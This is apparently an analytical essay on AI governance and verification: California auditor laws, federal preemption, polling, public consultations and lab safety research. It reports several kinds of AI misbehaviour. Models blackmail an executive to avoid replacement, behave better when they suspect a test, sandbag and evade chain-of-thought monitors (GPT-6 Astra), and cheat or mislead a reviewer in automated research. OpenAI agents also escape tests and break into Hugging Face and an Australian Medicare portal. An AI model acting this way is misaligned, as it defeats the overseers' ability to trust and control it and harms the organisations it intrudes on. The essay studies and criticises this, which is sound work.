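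Even an investigator who takes no fee may depend on the company it is investigating. METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR may well have been unable to afford the work without them, but OpenAI could refuse its next request for credits.

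California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

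No company has to hire an auditor. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The agency must also set up working groups on standards, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. It may consult consumer groups and trade unions but doesn't have to.

### Private regulators with a state licence

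SB 813 began as a much bolder scheme. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which a Fathom fellow wrote in his own name, makes the fullest argument for the original scheme. It starts with tort law, which lets people sue those who have injured them. If a swindler uses a model to rob a pensioner and the pensioner sues the developer, a jury that knows nothing about AI may set the industry's safety standard. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

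Ball also thinks it is wrong in principle to hold the developer responsible, just as nobody can sue the telephone company over a fraudster's calls. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to whoever drinks it, and asks whether the spring's owner should pay for everything that anybody then does with that intelligence.

In his scheme, a government commission licenses several private regulators, each of which publishes its own safety standards. A developer may choose one of these regulators, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer remains liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people.

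Ball expects private regulators to understand the technology better than civil servants and to adapt faster. Several regulators could try different methods, and the worse ones would lose customers. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a regulator whose negligence leads to a disaster, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

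That penalty may be too drastic to use. If most of the large labs had chosen the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. A commission would have many reasons to issue a warning instead.

The democratic objection, which is more fundamental, is that a legislature adopting the scheme would decide who may regulate AI but not how much danger the public has to accept. To keep politics out of the commission, Ball would deny it broad rule-making powers, so the standard would come from a private body that the company had picked and voters could not remove. His comparison with telephones and electricity does little to answer this objection because, as he acknowledges, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

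The pensioner also loses, without having agreed to it, a way to make a company explain itself. Beck counted the courts among the few places where an outsider can do this. Ball replies that very few tort cases reach trial and that it is better to prevent harm than to compensate for it. But companies settle because they fear a trial, and the certificate would remove that fear.

California's legislators seem to have been reluctant to give AI developers immunity in exchange for certification. In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove.

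A year later the bill included a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards. The governor would appoint five of the members. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, asked that the legislature appoint some members so that no branch of government would dominate, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to let it fill two seats. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

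Legislators removed the immunity that would have rewarded companies and the public commission that would have set the standard. The final law keeps a list of approved verifiers, but nobody is obliged to use them. Ball considered the immunity the main reason for a company to join, so it's hard to see who will hire the verifiers. The list may become useful if California later makes audits compulsory, as Illinois did.

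### Washington and the states

Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a White House Accord, but like the promises they had made in Seoul, it cannot be enforced.

The federal government has worked harder at stopping state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have suspended these laws for ten years. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging them. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*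 (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as complaining that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

Beck expected the state to arrive late, but he didn't foresee a national executive trying to undo laws that some legislatures had already passed.

The companies' case for a single national law has some merit. By the CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 131. Schruers gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. His association also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. This estimate is not much use as evidence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it rests on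 the association's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association expects if firms adopt AI faster.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June 2026. In exchange for overriding state laws, their draft would have made large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. This would have been a more demanding check than the one in Illinois, because the verifier would have judged whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

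The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and she wants special disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bipartisan National Governors Association also asked Congress in November to leave the states room to govern how people use AI (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, the head of the civil liberties group, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

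### Why the labs ask for rules

Some of the companies have asked for stricter laws than legislatures have passed. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted industry and government to experiment first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to airliners. In an essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, he called for compulsory tests by a qualified outsider for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

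A law like that would be strong evidence against Beck's argument, since it would let a public authority refuse a product before it went on sale. By then the company would already have paid for the training, as a drug company has paid for its research.

The labs may sincerely want regulation. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because a lab that stops alone achieves little, and a law that binds all of them would solve that problem. The Illinois law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million, which makes it less convincing than usual to argue that big companies like rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them.

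Beck's idea of borrowed legitimacy suggests another motive. If a government agency tests a model and approves it, the company can share the blame for any harm the model later causes. Amodei's proposal would still let the labs decide whether to build ever more capable systems, much as aviation regulators check whether an aeroplane is safe but don't decide whether people should fly. Companies can borrow legitimacy this way only if governments certify their models, which American governments have so far mostly declined to do.

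A company's position on particular bills is better evidence of its views on regulation than an essay. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 315 in 2026. It may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, or it may have preferred a bill that holds a company to rules it writes itself. If a lab backed a bill under which its next model could fail, that would settle the question.

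### What voters want

Opinion polls show little trust in technology companies, and not much more in the governments that might control them. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and about 120 AI researchers, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" About 26 per cent of the voters and 15 per cent of the researchers chose technology companies. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and NGOs, which the survey combined into one answer despite their differences. The voters were warier of national governments than the researchers were, and more likely to want AI development to slow down.

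A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The sample of researchers is weaker, because only 120 of the 8,000 invited agreed to take part.

The Pew Research Center put similar questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Yet 58 per cent worried more that the government would do too little about AI than that it would do too much. People seem to want rules from a government they don't expect to write good ones, so industry is relying for its legitimacy on a government that has little of its own.

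In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question makes caution sound easy to accept, since few people feel that they lose anything when AI develops more slowly. Support might fall if keeping the rules meant losing a job or going without a medicine.

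These polls are more than a year old. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The figure combines two subjects, so it may include people who object to a data centre's noise or electricity use but have no opinion about biological weapons. It still suggests that AI now affects elections, whereas Beck thought technology escaped their influence.

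### Asking the public how a model should behave

Two labs have consulted the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals online. The participants roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. They wrote more than 1,100 statements, and the researchers turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic was already using.

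Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the public's version. The model did as well as a comparable one on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. The effect on the company's products was modest. Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff had written.

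OpenAI published the results of its "collective alignment" work in August 2025. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked answers a model might give to contentious requests. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly matched. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and left others as they were.

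Anthropic's exercise did fairly well on Beck's condition that a round table should not assume the experts know best, because members of the public wrote the proposals. Anthropic also published their statements and votes. But only Americans could take part, although people in many other countries use Claude. Anthropic and its partner, not the participants, chose the method and decided how much support a statement needed. OpenAI included people from more countries but gave them less freedom, since they ranked answers to requests that the company had selected.

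Neither exercise meets the condition that the decision must be open. How a chatbot talks about abortion or religion matters when it talks to hundreds of millions of people. But both companies kept the right to ignore the participants, and neither asked them whether it should train the next model or how dangerous a model may be before somebody has to stop it.

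## What research inside the AI labs does and finds

Neither consultation dealt with how the labs find out that a model is dangerous. The labs leave that to in-house safety research, in which employees study the hazards of their own company's AI models. This seems to fit reflexive scientization closely, since computer scientists study the failures of their own products and publish what they find, except that Beck expected the criticism to come from rival disciplines, and here the critics work for the same firm as the makers.

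### Counting the papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39 per cent) were about better ways of using human judgements to train a model. Another 19 were about interpretability, the study of a model's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Ten dealt with unusual inputs and nine with tests for dangerous abilities. Only one was about creating an example of deception or similar misbehaviour to study it. None dealt with hazards that arise when AI systems interact, or with limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do.

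Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company gains from each kind of research, such as a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. They expected companies to do little work on three subjects: deliberately created examples of misbehaviour, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. The labs have since published many such examples of misbehaviour, so the forecast was largely wrong on that subject. This may be because the analysis left out the values of lab employees.

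*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research. The average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities.

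Safety was the subject of 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. But the companies wrote very little about what happens once people use a model. Only 4 per cent of their papers touched on risks in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Eight company papers dealt with misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Neither group produced a paper about people becoming addicted or attached to chatbots, although families had already sued one company, Character.ai, over this.

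Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A firm that documents the harm its chatbot does creates evidence for lawsuits against itself. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the universities had no product to protect and still managed only 6 per cent. Their problem was that the companies kept the records of how people use the models.

These counts are rough. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "addictive", so they will have missed papers that used other words. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. *IAPS Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a post about their study, notes that counting papers doesn't measure their quality. A commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* adds that labs rarely publish research that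 would improve their best models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

### An experiment with blackmail

In Anthropic's most widely reported experiment, published in June 2025, AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers gave sixteen models, including competitors' models, a harmless business goal and access to an invented company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

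The researchers then varied the story. The threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail, even when the new system would have had the same goal. A conflict of goals was also enough, without any threat. When the researchers removed both, the blackmail almost disappeared.

The situation was highly artificial. The researchers had put the compromising secret where the model would find it and made other ways out difficult, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in ordinary use. The 96 per cent rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. The experiment was meant to show whether the model's safety training had ruled out blackmail, and it had not.

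In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it answered that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it answered that it was a test. Tests may therefore underestimate how often a model would behave harmfully in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

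In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that they had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to go through a short set of rules against covert action before doing anything. Covert action included secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. In tests unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

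But after the training, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To check whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed such remarks and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better when they treat a situation as a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars also ran cleaner during emissions tests, but its engineers had written software to make them do so, whereas nobody at OpenAI had intended this result.

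Apollo and OpenAI discovered the problem only because they could read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. That year, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such notes a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

### Astra's system card

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence that such monitoring is fragile. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes complete an act of sabotage.

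OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned, meaning it stayed more reliably within its instructions and permissions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The two findings are hard to interpret together, because a fall in the number of flags may mean that a model misbehaves less or that the people and programs watching it miss more. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when researchers had told it to, and that they found no sign of secret messages in its ordinary text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, argues that the second claim is unjustified and that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI's figures can't settle this, and the company concludes that it needs ways of checking alignment beyond reading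 a model's reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes an insider as "deeply worried" by the trend.

The system card gives these results in more detail. It also covers Astra's ability to break into computer systems, attempts to talk it out of its rules, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and its treatment of users under 18. Anyone with an account can check some of this by recording how Astra answers when they try to make it break its rules, plant an instruction on a web page, or pose as a teenager.

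Outsiders do not have access to most of the evidence on alignment. They do not have OpenAI's 54,000 tasks or the version of the model without its safeguards, and OpenAI normally shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI left out any test results, which is how the antidepressant makers misled doctors.

### Claude as a safety researcher

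The labs hope that AI can do some of the safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failings of AI models, including flattery, deception and social bias. For each failing, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature and proposed a training method, which it had to write up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the score for the other copies to read.

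Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a test:

(score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model whose score rose from 40 to 55 out of 100 would have closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers used three to five tests for each failing and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. So a method could not score well by eliminating flattery in one setting and leaving it unchanged in another.

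For all ten failings, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the copies had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains were partial, however. In two runs on flattery, the complete system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failings. Claude, which cost about $4 an hour in usage fees, beat the best human idea on all seven, after a little over six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck.

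Another experiment is closer to what the labs plan for the future. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that audit, so the comparison probably makes its result look better than it was.

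A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, a copy tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The reviewer and the judge that confirmed the cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the same model did the research, approved it and checked it for cheating. When Beck wanted medicine to oppose medicine, he was thinking of doctors who might disagree with each other, which copies of one model may be less likely to do. The hidden test was a better safeguard because the copies had no access to it.

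The method also requires that somebody has already noticed the failing and learned to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this with the word "well-characterized" in their title, and they list unknown failings first among the remaining problems.

### Causes, mistakes and context

Beck would have judged this research by whether it removes causes, leaves room to correct mistakes and studies problems in context.

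Some of the labs' research treats the causes of problems, and some treats only the symptoms. A monitor that stops a model in the middle of a forbidden action treats a symptom. OpenAI says it also changed Astra's training data and the way it graded Astra's answers in training, which is closer to treating a cause. Interpretability research may one day explain why a model deceives. The cause of misuse is the ability itself, since a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help anyone make one. Yet only two of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about making a model forget dangerous skills, and customers often pay for those same skills.

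Beck would have looked for an earlier cause. He says that scientists, who used to break taboos, now also construct them by treating something people could change as an objective constraint (p. 157). Researchers then have to choose between studying the taboo and working around it (p. 169). In their experiments, the labs mostly assume that a more capable model will come next. Chen and colleagues come close to the taboo when they warn that safety may improve more slowly than ability, because harder failings take longer to observe. They suggest ways to speed up safety research but don't discuss slowing down the rest, an omission that is normal in a technical paper but also the kind Beck meant.

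The labs do better on correcting mistakes. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively, but only after users complained. Labs that publish their failures also admit that they are fallible, which Beck feared reactor operators would not do. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice, so the decline in readable reasoning matters. If each model helps to train the next, an unnoticed fault could pass to its successors and remain after the first model is withdrawn.

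In-house research is weakest on the context in which models are used. A rough count by Strauss and colleagues suggests that only 15 to 35 per cent of papers on testing looked seriously at models in use. When another company builds a product on a lab's model, the safeguards of the lab's own chatbot may be missing, and Strauss and colleagues found almost no published research on what these companies do instead. If a lonely teenager then comes to harm, the lab can blame the company that built the product, and that company can blame the model. Beck's leaking dump allowed blame to be shifted in much the same way. OpenAI's 54,000 tasks are a partial exception because they come from real work, but its own employees did that work.

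### How a safety technique became a product

Beck's remark that criticism can become "the motor of expansion" fits AI well. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of the largest group of papers in the count by Delaney and colleagues. In this method, people compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The lab then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

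In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of training from human feedback. They meant it as a contribution to safety, because they worried that machines would pursue the wrong goal when nobody could write the right one down as a formula. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define, by choosing between pairs of short video clips about 900 times.

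The technique proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method, which helped turn a program that continued texts into one that answered questions. As Delaney and colleagues put it, there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

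Safety research helped start the commercial race that the labs now say they can't leave, so people should be cautious when a lab presents the size of its safety research as a sign of restraint. Still, making models more useful is no objection to a safety technique, since a method that made them safer but duller might never have left the laboratory.

People often like to hear that they are right, so a side effect of training a model on their preferences is that it learns to agree with them. Researchers then began to study this flattery in its own right, and it was one of the ten failings that Chen and colleagues assigned Claude to correct.

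The example only partly fits Beck's account, in which public protest drives the expansion. In 2017 there was hardly any public protest about chatbots. Strauss and colleagues trace much alignment research to a small school of thought about human extinction, including the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So the worry came partly from outside the profession, as Beck would have expected, but from philosophers and the scientists they persuaded rather than from a frightened public.

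### The case for insiders

Much of this work could only have happened inside a lab. Outsiders can't try a different way of finishing a half-trained commercial model, as Anthropic did with the early version of Opus 4.8. They also can't normally study a model months before its release, when there is still time to change it. Counting only independent findings would exclude most of what anyone knows about the newest models.

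The labs also publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that its own model was level with the worst in its blackmail tests. OpenAI announced that Astra was harder to supervise on the day it began to release the model, despite a strong incentive to focus on something else. A blackmail result may still advertise a model's power, but reasoning that is difficult to check probably wouldn't persuade a customer such as a bank to buy Astra.

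Exxon's chairman publicly contradicted the company's scientists, who were right. OpenAI announced the bad news itself and still went ahead with the release, though it added extra monitoring of Astra. OpenAI was more honest than Exxon's chairman, but its example also shows that a company can publish a true and worrying result on the first page of its own summary without delaying a product.

Nobody outside the AI labs knows how many embarrassing results stay unpublished. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons. A lab may also have good reason not to publish, for instance if a paper would teach criminals how to get round a safeguard.

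### Outsiders who need an invitation

The best independent evaluators depend on the labs for access. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, which was more than METR usually got. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition and said it applied to none of its other reports. Readers may well trust METR's judgement, but they can't know whether the approval requirement changed the report.

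The UK AI Security Institute is in a stronger position because it is part of the government and publicly funded. It has tested models from several leading labs before their release, but only under voluntary agreements. No British law obliges a company to hand over a model, and a lab that the institute embarrassed too often might be slow to invite it again. The European Commission is the main exception to this dependence on the labs' cooperation, because it has the power to test a model itself.

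Universities are freer to say what they like but have far less money. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2021 the American government gave academic researchers $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. By 2024 industry was producing 90 per cent of notable models. Some academics take funding from the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that papers with such funding are cited more often and draw on a narrower range of work.

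Universities can still do useful work with small models that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues published their code and used such models for their main experiments, so a university department with a few good chips could check many of the results, though not the experiment on Opus 4.8.

To answer questions such as whether chatbots make people lonelier or give bad medical advice, researchers mostly need records of what people ask and what the model answers, not a secret model or a large computer. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved academics limited samples of these records, with private details removed. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would get some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks do when they report suspicious payments.

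The proposal would help most with the subjects that in-house research neglects. Its main difficulty is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst ideas, and few expect a researcher to read these conversations. Strauss and colleagues would add statistical noise to protect individuals. This works best for studying large patterns, but it might hide very rare cases, such as a conversation that ends in a death.

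## The events of 2026: who decided, who was told, who could object

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people, could study OpenAI's unreleased models without anyone's permission in July 2026 because the models had broken into its servers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, without the safeguards it gives its customers, and some of its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the test. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, apparently to find out how to pass the test.

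Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cite two people who said OpenAI recognised its agent only after Hugging Face's announcement.

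OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first security alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to the following day. OpenAI also admits that an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what that team had found, and OpenAI restarted the tests after some repairs. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's concession that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

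Beck wanted to protect employees who speak up about a hazard. Nobody appears to have silenced the team that saw the problem in May, but what it knew did not reach anyone who could both understand it and stop the tests. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, though everyone with the power to stop one still works for OpenAI. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have helped in July.

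### How long everyone else waited

Several other incidents came to light in the months after the break-in.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | Lag | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organizations | From April | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over two Hugging Face accounts and probe the site | From 13 May | Partly on 26 August, more in September | 15 weeks or longer | OpenAI in part, then an independent researcher |
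| An incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | September | 3 to 5 months | Google confirmed it |
| An OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Late September | About 14 weeks | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI told his government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July | 5 days, and 10 days for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face, the victim, then OpenAI |

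The shortest lag belongs to the case in which the victim noticed. Otherwise the public waited months.

The lag before a lab discloses an incident includes the time it took to notice, so a long lag doesn't prove that the lab hid something. OpenAI announced its part in the July break-in a day after discovering it, so nearly all of the delay came before the company knew. The late discovery is still worrying, because OpenAI was already watching for this kind of behaviour elsewhere. It ran programs that read its models' reasoning during much of its training, but not during these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

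Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed-off cybersecurity tests and entered real companies' systems. One lab's scandal probably led the others to check their own records, much as an explosion at one chemical firm used to worry the rest of the industry.

Outsiders found some of what OpenAI had missed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, discovered that the agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already described the theft of one user's credential, but other researchers who looked at Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence thought the activity went further than that, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

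The official outside investigation could not have filled this gap. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigate the July incident, and they published 91 pages on it. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their brief therefore did not cover why nobody had acted on the warning in May, which is the more important question for anyone interested in who was responsible.

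The table is certainly incomplete. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching.

### An email to a public address

In the Australian case, the victim didn't notice the intrusion. On 18 June, an OpenAI model was looking for figures on government spending on medicines for skin disease in parts of the state of Victoria. When it had trouble getting them, it entered a non-public part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

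OpenAI learned of this in August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, the company emailed a publicly listed address at the agency that runs Medicare. The public heard about the intrusion later that month from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who also raised it at the United Nations General Assembly.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to anyone, and that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical people to tell. He also said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its "voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian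 government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

A company had entered a foreign government's computer system, and its employees believed that telling the government was voluntary and that they had to invent the rules for doing so. The government is looking into whether disclosure is voluntary under Australian law.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that, without OpenAI's email, the breach "might not have been discovered". Beck thought people depended on experts to tell them about radiation because they could not see it. The Australians similarly depended on OpenAI, the intruder, to tell them about the breach. They also have little prospect of checking its account themselves, since OpenAI says it is searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

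The committee had no power over OpenAI's next training run, but its questions had some effect. OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when it has only partial information. It told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, shortly before the hearing. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. He may well be right, but the evidence is again a lab's report on its own records.

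The same events prompted investigations in the United States. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and by the end of the month the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating the whole industry. Such investigations can uncover documents that a company would not release voluntarily. But they start after the harm is done and usually take far longer than a lab needs to train its next model.

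### Who stopped the training, and who restarted it

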